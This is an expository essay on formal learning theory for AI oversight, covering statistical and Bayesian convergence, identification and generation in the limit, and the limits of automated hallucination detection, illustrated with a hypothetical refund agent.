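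Genin and Kelly worked out which questions allow identification in chance, assuming independent samples. In their model, a world is a probability distribution instead of a complete log. Two worlds are close if workable tests have nearly the same chance of rejecting a claim in both. For the refund agent, this means the two failure rates are close. Some method identifies the true answer in chance if and only if each possible answer is a countable union of closed sets. "The rate is exactly 1%" and its negation both meet this condition. Without the independence assumption, no method could verify or refute the claim that the rate is exactly 1%, even in the limit.

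Their theorem on verification also explains why "rarely" is easier to establish than "never". A claim is *verifiable in chance* if, for any permitted risk of error, some method has at most that risk of accepting the claim when it is false, and becomes ever more likely to accept it as data accumulate when it is true. Genin and Kelly prove that these claims are exactly the open sets. "The rate is below 1%" is open because all rates close enough to a rate below 1% are also below 1%, whereas "the rate is zero" is not open because other rates lie arbitrarily close to zero. Verifying an open claim can still take a long time. For example, an overseer needs about 100,000 runs to tell a rate of 0.9% from one of 1% with a 5% risk of error either way.

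A method that identifies the truth in chance can become less reliable for a while as data accumulate. The Encyclopedia describes a vaccine trial with 1,000 patients in which the statistical method has a 90% chance of correctly finding that the vaccine works. In a second trial with 1,500 patients, that chance is only 80%. This drop is a *chance reversal*, and it corresponds to a failure to replicate a true result.

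The same thing can happen with the refund agent. Suppose the overseer uses a standard test with a 5% risk of passing an agent that fails on 1% of runs. The test allows no incidents in samples of 299 to 472 runs, and allows one when the sample reaches 473. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing with 299 runs. With 472 runs, the chance falls to 62% because the agent has more chances to fail. With 473 runs, it rises to 92% because the test now allows one incident.

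The Encyclopedia reports that commonly used methods are prone to such reversals, but that Konstantin Genin showed how to keep them small in many situations. The limit on their size must apply to the total drop, as Lin describes it, however many observations the overseer adds. In the refund example, each extra run lowers the chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but together the runs lower it by 12 points.

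Limiting reversals ensures that collecting more data doesn't leave an overseer with a worse test. The overseer still can't tell how likely today's verdict is to be right, because that depends on the unknown failure rate. The rule of three is more useful for Friday's decision because it limits the risk of passing a bad agent, whatever the agent's failure rate.

### Sample sizes that no algorithm can calculate

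A result about language generation in the limit supports the deadline view. In this problem, a learner sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce new strings in that language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner can do this for any countable collection of languages. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked how many examples the learner needs.

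For a finite collection, some number of example strings is always enough. The number needed is one more than the size of the largest finite overlap between candidates, because a learner that has seen every string the remaining candidates share has no new string it can safely produce.

This number can be enormous even for simple languages. Suppose the alphabet consists of the symbols 1 to 20. In one language, every odd symbol appears at most once and every even symbol at least once. In the other, these rules are swapped. A string that belongs to both must contain each symbol exactly once, so the languages share every ordering of the 20 symbols, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ strings. At a billion examples a second, seeing them all would take 77 years.

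Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples for collections of context-free languages, even collections of only two. The grammars of these languages can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. The proof turns any computer program into a pair of grammars, each of which checks half of the transitions between the program's steps, so a string belongs to both languages only if it is a complete record of the program running until it halts. Every step in the record ends with one of two separator symbols, so a program that halts after *t* steps produces 2ᵗ shared strings.

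If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient number of examples, that number would be an upper bound on how many steps the program could take before halting. Anyone could then run the program for that many steps and find out whether it ever halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

We can therefore have a proof that a learner will eventually succeed but no way to calculate when. Butoi and Cotterell (2026) found in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* that this remains true for context-free languages even if the learner can ask a limited number of questions about which strings belong to the language. For some simpler classes, such questions can exponentially reduce the number of examples the learner needs.

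These results describe the worst case, in which the learner may see all the shared strings before anything more informative. Arenas and colleagues note that generation may be practical if the languages that models actually encounter have small overlaps.

### What would count against the deadline view

Overseers could check whether deadline guarantees hold in practice by giving the 300-run test to agents already known to fail on at least 1% of runs in real use. If clearly more than 5% of these agents passed, the test runs would not be independent or would not resemble real use, and overseers could not rely on the stated bound for that kind of agent.

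The claim that *only* such guarantees are useful has a different weakness, because some important questions don't allow them. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson report that in some standard settings, methods for discovering causes converge to the truth but none converges uniformly. An overseer may need to know whether a change in training caused a fall in incidents or coincided with it. If only guarantees with a deadline were useful, no method for answering that question would be worth having in those settings. Learning theorists can still compare the available methods by how often each has to retract a conclusion, and that comparison is useful to an overseer who has to act on some answer.

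## Whether the Bayesian guarantee is strong enough

Bayesians and learning theorists agree on the convergence theorem but disagree about how much assurance it gives. A Bayesian overseer's probabilities converge to the truth except in a failure set of worlds, to which the overseer's own prior gives probability zero. Learning theorists question the choice of that prior, and Bayesians answer that the overseer has no other measure to use. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability*, argues that the measure is your own degree of belief, so it makes no sense for you to ask why you should believe that the real world lies outside the failure set, because you already believe it.

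Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), turned the learning theorists' worry into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Belot argues that for some questions, an open-minded overseer will fail on a typical log and yet must be certain of success.

### An overseer with an open mind

Overseer C, who gives "never fails" probability zero, is certain from the start that the refund agent's incidents will never stop. Overseer A, who gives "never fails" probability 0.5, becomes certain of this at the first incident. Neither could ever recognise an agent that had a few incidents and then recovered.

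Overseer D is more open-minded. D gives probability 0.5 to an agent that fails at random on half its runs forever, and spreads the other 0.5 over all the logs with finitely many incidents. Half of that second 0.5 goes to the log with no incidents, a quarter to the log whose last incident is at run 1, an eighth to the logs whose last incident is at run 2, and so on. Logs whose last incident is at the same run get equal shares.

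If an incident occurs at run 10, D's probability that the incidents will stop falls to about 0.0015, whatever happened before. If clean runs follow, it climbs to 0.5 by run 20 and passes 0.99 at run 27. If the clean runs never end, it converges to 1, so D recognises every agent that recovers. But an incident at run 28 would send the probability below one in a hundred million. With clean runs after that, it would return to 0.5 at run 56 and pass 0.99 at run 63. If an agent has incidents at runs 10, 28, 64, 136 and so on, with each gap about twice as long as the one before, D's probability swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

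Belot calls an overseer *open-minded* about a claim if, after every finite log, some continuation would raise the overseer's probability for the claim to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. An overseer who never fails on this question would have to be open-minded, because any finite log could come from an agent that recovers or from one that doesn't. But an adversary can make any overseer fail, and Belot shows that after every finite log, some continuation lies in the overseer's failure set.

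### Meagre and typical sets

Belot uses topology to judge the size of a failure set without relying on anyone's prior. Some claims can be refuted by further evidence whatever the log so far. "There will be at most three incidents" is one, because four more incidents would refute it. A set of worlds is *meagre* if there is a list of such claims, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that every world in the set satisfies at least one of them. A property is *typical* if the worlds without it form a meagre set. Every world with finitely many incidents satisfies one of the claims "no incidents", "at most one", "at most two" and so on, so these worlds form a meagre set, and a typical log has infinitely many incidents.

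The Banach–Mazur game gives a more intuitive test of whether a set of worlds is meagre. Two players, an opener and a saboteur, take turns writing the log, and each adds as many lines as they like. The set is meagre exactly when the saboteur has a strategy for keeping the finished log out of it, whatever the opener writes.

The saboteur defeats D by using each turn to add clean runs until D's probability passes 0.99, then incidents until it falls below 0.01. D's probability therefore swings forever on the finished log, so the worlds in which D succeeds form a meagre set. A similar strategy works against every open-minded overseer. This strengthens the adversary argument, in which the adversary had to write the whole log.

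| Overseer | Probability that the incidents will stop | When the overseer fails | On a typical log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 from the first incident onward | The agent has incidents but recovers | Converges to the truth |
| C | Always 0 | The incidents stop, or never start | Converges to the truth |
| D | Rises with clean runs and falls with incidents | The incidents never stop, but long enough clean stretches keep recurring | Swings forever |

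Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods do no better, since the same argument applies to any method whose answer could still change after any finite amount of evidence. He objects to the Bayesian's certainty of success. Someone might choose D's prior as the best available and still think there is some chance that the log will be one that defeats it, but a Bayesian cannot coherently think both.

One could defend the guarantee by dismissing the worlds in the failure set as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that we are all dreaming. Belot replies that nothing in these worlds hides the truth from the overseer, who sees every mark correctly and eventually rules out each false hypothesis about the complete log. One could also call open-minded priors irrational. Belot finds this strange too, because someone who watches a system that is probably chaotic but possibly periodic need not expect any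 finite record to settle the matter for good.

A related problem affects every prior, open-minded or not. Suppose an overseer announces the probability of an incident before each run. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesians are certain their forecasts will match the observed frequencies on average, both on the runs where they forecast at least 50% and on the rest. On a typical log the two won't match, because the saboteur can write "incident" whenever the forecast is below 50% and "clean" otherwise.

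### Modesty without countable additivity

*Bayesian Humility* (Elga 2016) replies that Belot's argument does not work against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. The convergence theorem depends on that rule, so without it an overseer may coherently expect not to converge to the truth.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, support this reply with an older argument by Bruno de Finetti. It seems permissible to think that a lottery with one ticket for every whole number is fair, but countable additivity forbids this because it requires the tickets' probabilities to sum to one. They sum to infinity if every ticket has the same positive probability, and to zero if every ticket has probability zero. De Finetti concluded that countable additivity is too strict to be a requirement of reason. *Beyond Finite Additivity*, however, defends a rule that prohibits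 such a lottery, while leaving open whether to adopt countable additivity itself.

Nielsen and Stewart then prove that an overseer who gives up the rule can be modest about many questions at once. The overseer can extend any probabilities for finite logs to claims about the infinite future in a way that gives probability 1 to every typical set of worlds, including every typical failure set.

But such modesty may be useless to an overseer. An example is the earlier even mixture of C's opinion with one that matches it on every finite log but is certain that the incidents will stop. An overseer with this prior gives the claim a probability of 0.5 forever, so it correctly expects not to converge to the truth, but it can't learn anything about the claim.

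Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, found a worse problem. They consider the claim that the observed incident rate will keep swinging forever between values near 0% and values near 100%, as it does in typical logs. One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions allows an overseer to mix two priors equally. The first is C's prior, which gives the claim probability 0. The second is an unusual prior that gives probability 1 to every typical set, and so to the claim, but also to every finite beginning of one particular log. As soon as the real log departs from that one, conditioning eliminates the unusual prior, and the overseer becomes certain that the claim is false. The overseer initially gave the claim probability 0.5, and so gave probability 0.5 to ending up certain of a falsehood.

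Gong and colleagues deny that this is modesty in any useful sense. Once the overseer is certain, every decision that depends on the claim will be the same whether the overseer is right or wrong. They don't know whether this also happens with the construction that leaves the overseer's probabilities for all finite logs unchanged. But that overseer is certain, before reading any of the log, that the incident rate will swing forever, and no evidence can change this.

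Elga is right that an overseer can coherently expect to fail. But we want overseers to be modest because modesty should make them cautious, such as by keeping a person in the loop after a long clean stretch. In these examples it has no such effect.

### Does topology measure the right thing?

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues attack Belot's standard itself. According to Nielsen and Stewart, they read Belot as requiring that nobody give probability 1 to a meagre set, and they show that this has unacceptable consequences. For example, someone who believes a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the set of sequences in which heads come up half the time in the long run. This set is meagre, because a saboteur can keep adding long stretches of heads and long stretches of tails. The requirement would therefore make it irrational ever to believe that a coin is fair.

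Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot doesn't need such a strong requirement. The argument needs only the premise that an overseer is sometimes allowed to give a typical failure set positive probability, and countable additivity rules this out. But they concede that nobody has explained when or why an overseer's confidence should depend on what is topologically typical.

The comparison of A, C and D gives a further reason for doubt. C never learns anything about whether the incidents will stop, but it converges to the truth on a typical log because typical logs have infinitely many incidents. Only D recognises every agent that recovers. D's probability also falls close to zero at each late incident, so it never converges to 1 if the incidents continue. D therefore verifies the claim in the limit, which is the best anyone can do without further assumptions. A standard on which C does better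 than D is a poor guide to choosing an overseer. But this doesn't show that D should be certain of success, so that part of Belot's objection still holds.

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, questions both the standard and the ideal of an open mind. No prior can be open-minded about every claim, because none can give every infinite log a positive probability. Closing one's mind can also be reasonable. Suppose someone believes that a coin has a fixed bias, possibly so strong that it always lands the same way. After seeing one head and one tail, this person will be certain, without being dogmatic, that the sequence will never become constant.

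Huttegger's own proposal starts from the fact that overseers never see an infinite log. If a prior gives positive probability to every finite log, then any finite log in a failure world also occurs in a success world, and vice versa, so an overseer can't tell from any finite amount of data which kind of world this is. Huttegger therefore adopts Andrey Kolmogorov's 1948 framework, which takes events rather than complete worlds as basic. It treats two claims as the same if the prior probability that they differ in truth value is zero. The failure set is then identical to the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions.

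This removes the exceptions, but the prior still determines which claims count as the same. The claim that the incidents will stop is identical to the impossible event in C's version of the framework, but not in D's. Huttegger acknowledges that moving to the framework amplifies differences of this kind, so a learning theorist can still ask who chose the prior.

### Which questions are affected

Zaffora Blando asks how many questions have the feature that Belot describes, leaving aside whether Belot is right. The answer depends on how complex the claim is. Her positive results assume that the overseer gives every finite log a nonzero probability.

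If a fixed run is certain to prove or disprove a claim, a Bayesian overseer reaches the truth in every world. If the claim is verifiable, refutable or something a method can settle in the limit, the overseer reaches the truth on a typical log. The guarantee fails further up the hierarchy. For every computable prior, there is a claim one level up for which the overseer succeeds only on a meagre set of logs. One example is the claim that the log is random relative to the overseer's prior, meaning that it passes every Martin-Löf test for that prior. The overseer always gives this claim probability 1, whatever the log contains, but typical logs fail at least one of these tests.

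Her positive result for the simpler claims is less reassuring than it looks. The proof uses a theorem of René Baire, which implies that for any such claim, a typical log has a finite beginning that proves or disproves it. The overseer only has to wait for that point. For "There will never be an incident", the typical logs are those that contain an incident. C fails on the one log where the claim is true, but that log isn't typical. An overseer can therefore succeed on every typical log and still never recognise a perfect agent.

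### Can updating itself cost reliability?

The objection so far has been that Bayesians are too sure of themselves. A more serious objection would be that Bayesian updating prevents an overseer from finding truths that other methods can find.

Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. In a 1963 criticism, Putnam showed how to construct, for any such formula that a program can compute, a pattern that the formula never learns to predict. In a simplified version, we build the pattern one run at a time. We calculate the formula's probability that the next run will have an incident, then write "clean" if it is at least one half and "incident" if it is less.

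After *n* runs with *s* incidents, C's prior gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next run has an incident, a formula of the kind Carnap studied. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first mark is "clean". It then falls to 1/3, so the next mark is "incident", which brings it back to 1/2. The resulting log alternates between clean runs and incidents forever. A person would notice the pattern within a dozen lines, but C never gives the mark that comes next a probability above 1/2.

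This kind of argument is called *diagonal*, because it builds a case that differs from the formula's favoured prediction at every step. C could avoid failing on this particular log by reserving some probability for the alternating pattern. But that would change the formula, and the same construction would produce a new log on which the new formula fails. A program could always predict every line of such a log, because someone who knows the formula could write one.

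Putnam contrasted such formulas with scientists, who can adopt a newly proposed hypothesis and keep it until the evidence refutes it. A predictor whose prior gives positive probability to every pattern a program can generate would eventually learn to predict each of them, but no program can compute that prior. The construction also works against non-Bayesian predictors, as long as they are fixed programs. Putnam's argument therefore counts against a single computable formula that learns everything, not against Bayesian updating itself.

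The philosopher John Earman conjectured that if some method can settle a question in the limit, then a Bayesian with a suitable prior can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cory Juhl proved this for evidence with only two possible observations at each step, which includes a log of clean runs and incidents. The choice of prior still matters, because A reaches the truth about "There will never be an incident" in every possible world, while C fails if the agent is perfect.

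Earman's conjecture concerns ideal Bayesians, who may use priors that no program can compute. Kelly and Schulte proved that updating can make overseers less reliable if they have to calculate their probabilities. Their example is again the hypothesis whose predictions no program can compute. A program can refute this hypothesis only if it sometimes waits until after the first contradiction to reject it. A Bayesian can't wait, because updating on evidence that contradicts a hypothesis reduces its probability to zero.

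As before, an immediate response would reveal the predictions, since only records that agree with the hypothesis can leave it with a probability above zero. If a Bayesian's probability for the hypothesis converged to the truth in every world, the predictions would therefore be no harder to define than the Bayesian's probabilities. But Kelly and Schulte chose predictions that no formula of arithmetic can define, so no such formula can define the probabilities of a Bayesian who succeeds.

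Kelly and Schulte built the hypothesis for this purpose, and they ask whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest has the same properties. They also note that a Bayesian whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic still expects to succeed with probability one. They leave readers to decide whether success in every world is too strict a standard or probability one is too weak, but remind them that in this case a program does succeed in every world. For an overseer who uses a program, the practical lesson is that one allowed to revise its verdicts late and untidily can sometimes do better than one that has to keep its probabilities coherent after every observation.

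### AI claims that the dispute affects

The dispute makes no difference to forecasts about a fixed number of future runs, since the log will eventually show whether they were right. It also makes little difference to the claim "The agent will never leak a password", because any overseer who gives some probability to a perfect record, as A does, reaches the truth in every world where the log records every leak.

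The dispute over harder claims disappears if the overseer makes the strong assumption that the agent eventually settles into one habit, so that either all but finitely many runs are clean or all but finitely many are incidents. The possible worlds can then be numbered, and the overseer can give each a positive probability. As the log grows, it rules out more of the other worlds, and the probability of the true world approaches one. The overseer's probabilities therefore converge to the truth about every claim in every possible world, which satisfies learning theorists as well as Bayesians.

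Without such an assumption, the dispute affects claims that a model has stopped making things up, claims that an agent will eventually answer every request, and claims about long-run error rates. A and C are both certain that the agent has some long-run incident rate. They would remain certain forever, even if good and bad periods alternated and kept getting longer, so that the observed rate never settled.

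A further problem arises when the overseer uses a log that sorts incidents into kinds to estimate how often each kind occurs, assuming that runs are independent and the frequencies are fixed. Belot recounts David Freedman's results from the 1960s on such questions. If the number of possible kinds is finite, every prior that gives every range of frequencies some probability will almost certainly lead to the true ones. If the number is infinite, a typical prior still meets that condition but leads to the truth only for a meagre set of possible frequencies. Some priors can even be expected to make the overseer confident of the wrong frequencies. Other priors work for all possible frequencies, but the overseer has to choose one deliberately.

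For the claim that incidents will stop, the logs on which D fails are plausible. Developers might patch an agent after each incident, with each patch lasting about twice as long as the one before but always eventually failing. D gives that pattern probability zero and will repeatedly assign more than 99% probability to the claim that the latest patch has ended the problem. Before relying on a figure like that, the person responsible for the agent should ask which patterns of recurring failure the prior rules out, and why.

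## What evidence the overseer needs: detecting false outputs

Every log so far has come with correct marks. Marking an AI system's statements correctly requires knowing whether they are true. Suppose the refund agent also answers customers' questions, and the overseer wants a *detector*, a program that gives a running verdict on the claim "this model states no falsehoods". Whether any detector can settle this claim depends on the evidence it gets about what is true.

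For example, customers ask whether the manufacturer's warranty covers a repair in month 5, 30 or 200 after purchase, and the agent always says yes. The overseer doesn't know the terms of the warranty, which may last a fixed number of months or a lifetime. The only evidence is a file of repairs that the manufacturer has paid for, with the month of each. The file leaves out refused claims.

### Learning from true examples alone

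Gold's 1967 model of language learning has the same structure. A language here is any set of strings, and the learner knows that the true language is on a countable list of candidates. An adversary reveals the strings of the true language one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually reveal every one. The learner names a candidate after each string. Nobody tells it which strings are outside the language or whether its guesses are right.

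In the warranty example, each candidate is a set of covered months. A warranty of *n* months gives the set {1, …, *n*}, and a lifetime warranty gives the set of all positive whole numbers. If the overseer could rule out a lifetime warranty, identification in the limit would be easy. The overseer would guess that coverage ends with the latest month in the file, and this guess would be correct and stay correct once the last covered month had appeared.

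Adding the lifetime warranty to the list makes identification impossible. Suppose a learner can identify every limited warranty. The adversary repeatedly shows it a repair in month 1. A one-month warranty would produce exactly these examples, so the learner must eventually guess "one month". The adversary then adds a repair in month 2 and repeats months 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "two months", then adds month 3, and so on. The finished file contains every month, so the warranty is for life, but the learner never settles on that answer. The auditors who could report only "at least one fault", "at least two" and so on had the same problem.

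Gold's negative theorem is that no learner can identify even all the regular languages from true examples alone. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The warranty example is enough to prove the theorem, because its sets become regular languages if we write each number as a row of strokes.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which lists of candidates a learner can handle. Each candidate C must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings in C such that no candidate that is a proper subset of C contains them all. The 12-month warranty has the tell-tale {12}, because any warranty on the list that covers month 12 also covers months 1 to 11. The lifetime warranty has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of months, a limited warranty that ends with the latest of them covers them all.

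If every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can guess the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared. A candidate that lacks some true string is ruled out when that string appears. A candidate that is too large never qualifies, because if its whole tell-tale appeared, the true language would contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of the candidate, which the definition forbids. If some candidate has no tell-tale, the adversary can always find a smaller candidate that fits everything shown so far, and can defeat the learner as in the warranty example. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) describes the same obstacle in topological terms. Identification fails when a candidate is a limit point of smaller candidates, as the lifetime warranty is a limit point of the limited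 ones.

An overseer could keep several guesses open. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) shows that a learner who may name *k* candidates at a time can succeed exactly when the list splits into *k* parts that are each identifiable. The warranty list splits into two such parts, the limited warranties and the lifetime one, so an overseer who always names both "cover ends with the latest month on file" and "lifetime" will eventually have the truth among the guesses and keep it there. But the overseer still can't tell whether the agent is telling customers the truth, because that depends on which of the two guesses is right. For some other simple lists, no finite number of guesses is enough.

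### From identification to detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, adapt Gold's model to detectors. An adversary picks the set of true statements from the list of candidates, and the set of statements the model makes, which can be any set. At each step the detector reads one more true statement, checks whether the model makes each of finitely many statements, and says whether the model makes any false ones. The detector succeeds if, whatever the adversary chose, its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify the candidates on the list.

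If a learner can identify the truth, the detector uses the learner's current guess as its standard. At step *t*, it checks the first *t* statements in a fixed ordering of all possible statements and accuses the model if the model makes any of them that the guess excludes. The guess is eventually correct, and any falsehood the model states is somewhere in the ordering, so the detector eventually finds it.

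The converse, building a learner from a detector, is harder. The learner runs a copy of the detector on each candidate, treating the candidate as the set of statements some model makes. A candidate that lacks a true statement is ruled out when that statement appears among the examples. A candidate that is too large contains falsehoods, so the detector eventually flags it. The learner chooses the first candidate that fits the examples and that the detector does not flag, and this is eventually the true one.

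No detector can therefore handle the warranty list. Suppose an agent always says "covered". While the file contains only month 1, the detector must eventually accuse the agent, because the warranty might last only one month. The adversary then adds month 2, waits for another accusation, adds month 3, and so on. Every month eventually enters the file, so the agent never says anything false, but the detector accuses it infinitely often.

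The claim "every statement the agent makes is true" is still refutable in the limit if the overseer has a file of true examples. It has the same form as "every request eventually receives an acknowledgement", with the agent's statements as the requests and the file's entries as the acknowledgements. The same method therefore works if the overseer tracks the agent's oldest unconfirmed statement.

### A list that detectors can handle

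Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a mistaken example. Their candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and they state that no detector exists for this list. In fact, every candidate has a tell-tale. For the multiples of *i*, it is {*i*}, because any candidate that contains *i* contains all multiples of *i*.

A learner can identify the true candidate by computing the greatest common divisor of the examples. If the truth is the multiples of *k*, every example is a multiple of *k*, so the divisor is never smaller than *k*, and it equals *k* by the time *k* appears. A detector can accuse any model that outputs a number not divisible by the current divisor. In the table, the true statements are the even numbers, as in the paper's example. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 is truthful, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 is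 not.

| New example | Greatest common divisor so far | Verdict on the multiples of 4 | Verdict on the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Falsehoods | Falsehoods |
| 18 | 6 | Falsehoods | Falsehoods |
| 8 | 2 | No falsehoods | Falsehoods |
| 10 | 2 | No falsehoods | Falsehoods |

The first example also sets a mind-change bound. Each change at least halves the divisor, so if the first example is 12, the learner can change its guess at most three times.

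The simple rule of always naming the first candidate that fits the examples does fail on this list. A learner who follows it will name the multiples of 1 forever, because they include every positive whole number. But other rules succeed, and the mistake does not affect the theorem. It shows that an overseer should check the list of candidates for tell-tales before concluding that detection is hopeless.

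### What labels change

Suppose the manufacturer also sends the overseer its refused claims. Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem covers the case in which every possible statement eventually appears, correctly labeled "true" or "false". A detector then exists for every countable list. It outputs "no falsehoods" until it receives a statement labeled "false" that the model makes, and it outputs "falsehoods" from then on. A single refused repair in month 25 is enough to expose the agent that always answers "covered".

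This method is to trust the AI until the first incident. Labels make the claim refutable, so the detector needs at most one mind change. The detector doesn't use the list of candidates, so the overseer needs no assumptions about which statements might be true. Gold proved that, for every countable list, a learner can also identify the whole truth from labelled examples, but this can take many more mind changes.

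The detector requires an assurance that someone will eventually label each false statement the model makes as false. True statements don't need labels, because the detector acts only on the label "false". For warranty claims, the manufacturer can identify the false ones. But if the agent says that its rewritten accounting code is correct and nobody has the skill to check it, a falsehood may never be labelled.

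Even a perfectly skilled reviewer cannot always label a statement. For example, if the agent wrongly says "this system will one day leak a password", no finite log can show that the statement is false. A one-change detector is therefore safe only if the model's statements are refutable and someone looks for the refutations. Every label must also be correct, because one true statement labelled "false" makes the detector permanently flag an honest model.

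A reviewer may be able to see that exactly one of an agent's two answers is true without knowing which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners who receive only such pairs. When the data contain no errors, pairs are less informative than true examples. Suppose either the statements a₁, a₂, … are all true and b₁, b₂, … are all false, or the reverse. The pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on fit both possibilities, while one true example would show which is correct.

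Errors can reverse this ranking. Suppose every statement is true except one, and the overseer wants to find the exception. A file of supposedly true examples that may contain one mistake could list every statement, which wouldn't help the overseer. Pairs of statements still help, because each correct pair must include the false statement. Li and colleagues' learner counts how many pairs omit each statement, and it succeeds as long as only finitely many pairs are wrong, even if nobody knows how many.

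### Right for good, but beyond proof

Producing true statements can be much easier than detecting false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) solved language generation in the limit with an algorithm that works in Gold's setting for infinite languages, including on lists of languages where identification fails.

After *t* examples, the algorithm considers the first *t* candidates and discards any that don't contain all *t* examples. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. Eventually, the only candidates left before the true language are ones that contain all of it, and from then on the true language is critical. Any later critical candidate must lie inside the true language. The algorithm generates from the last critical candidate, so its strings are then always true. Since it can't compare infinite sets in full, it compares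 longer and longer beginnings of them until it finds a new string to output.

Generation can be possible even when identification is not. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for each *s* ≥ 0, the set of integers from −*s* upward. No learner can identify the true candidate, because the adversary can keep revealing smaller numbers, just as it kept adding months to the warranty. But a generator that names positive integers not yet shown is never wrong, since every candidate contains them.

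A detector can clear this cautious generator for the same reason. But now consider a model that outputs every whole number. If the true language contains all the whole numbers, this model is never wrong. Yet any detector that catches the model whenever it is wrong will, for some order of examples, keep flagging it forever even when it is right. A model can therefore be permanently correct even though no reliable detector can establish that it is.

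The two models differ in *breadth*, the share of the truth that a model covers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may generate from an ever narrower part of the true language. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) that this part can have zero density, but that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei always covers at least half of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. Covering all the true strings that have not yet appeared is possible only under Angluin's condition, so a generator with full breadth faces the same obstacle as a detector. A model that says little can therefore build a record of true statements more easily, and that record may give an overseer no evidence of how the model would do on harder questions.

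### Examples of harm are not enough

Some true statements are harmful, such as one that reveals a customer's home address. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this problem with two unknown languages that can overlap, a target language and a harmful one. The learner sees examples from both, each labeled with the language it comes from, and has to find the safe language, which is the target language without its harmful strings.

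Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that harmful examples don't make safe identification possible in general, even though they resemble the negative labels that made detection possible. In their counterexample, the target language contains every integer. The positive odd numbers are safe, zero and the positive even numbers are harmful, and the negative numbers are harmful either down to some limit or without limit. Each time the learner guesses where the harmful negative numbers end, the adversary reveals the next one as harmful. In the finished sequence, all the negative numbers are harmful, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

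The paper attributes this failure to the absence of some negative examples, but in this construction every harmful number eventually appears with its label. The learner never receives confirmation that a number is safe, because any example from the target language may later appear among the harmful ones. An overseer with a complete list of past complaints is in a similar position if a statement missing from the list could be either harmless or harmful but not yet reported.

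Generating safe strings isn't easy either. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the generator to give a stop signal when there are no safe strings or only finitely many. They prove that an algorithm that could always do this would solve Gold's identification problem. A learner could compare two candidate languages by treating one as the target and the other as harmful, then checking whether the algorithm produced a safe string or a stop signal. The results would show which candidates are contained in others, so the learner could always choose a smallest one that fits the examples.

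Safe generation is possible if every candidate target language has infinitely many strings outside every candidate harmful language. The learner then makes a narrow guess about the target language and a broad guess about the harmful one, and generates strings that are in the first but not the second. Safe generation is also possible if only finitely many strings in the target language are harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, while it may be achievable under a narrow one.

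A proof checker also provides only some of the labels an overseer might want. It rejects every invalid proof but cannot identify which valid theorems are valuable. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flood and Harvest* that adding a perfect checker does not enlarge the range of cases in which a generator can produce all the valuable theorems and nothing else. The checker does let a generator produce all the valuable theorems without asserting anything false, but the generator then also produces worthless ones. Similarly, a program that catches every arithmetic error in the refund agent's output would not help an overseer decide which correctly calculated refunds break the shop's policy.

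### Watching the computation

An overseer may be able to check each answer without knowing the rule that produces it. Suppose the refund agent's code turns order details into refund amounts, and the overseer wants to learn exactly which function it computes. Gold proved that no algorithm can learn every computable function in the limit from inputs and outputs, even if every input eventually appears with its output.

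This doesn't conflict with his positive theorem on labelled examples, in which the learner can check any string against any candidate. Here the candidates are programs, and if one has been running on an input for a long time, the learner can't tell whether it is about to give the right output or will run forever.

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that rough information about running times removes this obstacle. For each input, the learner also sees an upper limit on the number of steps the computation took, which need only be correct up to some unknown constant factor. The learner can list all pairs of a program and a possible factor, and reject a pair as soon as the program gives a wrong output or exceeds the time limit multiplied by that factor. Every incorrect pair can now be refuted, so the learner can bet on the first pair that the evidence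 has not refuted. An overseer who knows in advance that the code runs in polynomial time doesn't need to see the running times.

Papazov and Flammarion also study a learner who watches each visible step of a computation. For a Turing machine, the learner sees every symbol the machine reads and writes and every move it makes, but not its internal state. This too is enough for learning in the limit. The general method can take an enormous amount of computation, because it searches through a number of machines that grows faster than exponentially with the size of the right one. No program can calculate which inputs would be enough to identify a given machine's function, so again the learner is certain to succeed eventually, but nobody can say when.

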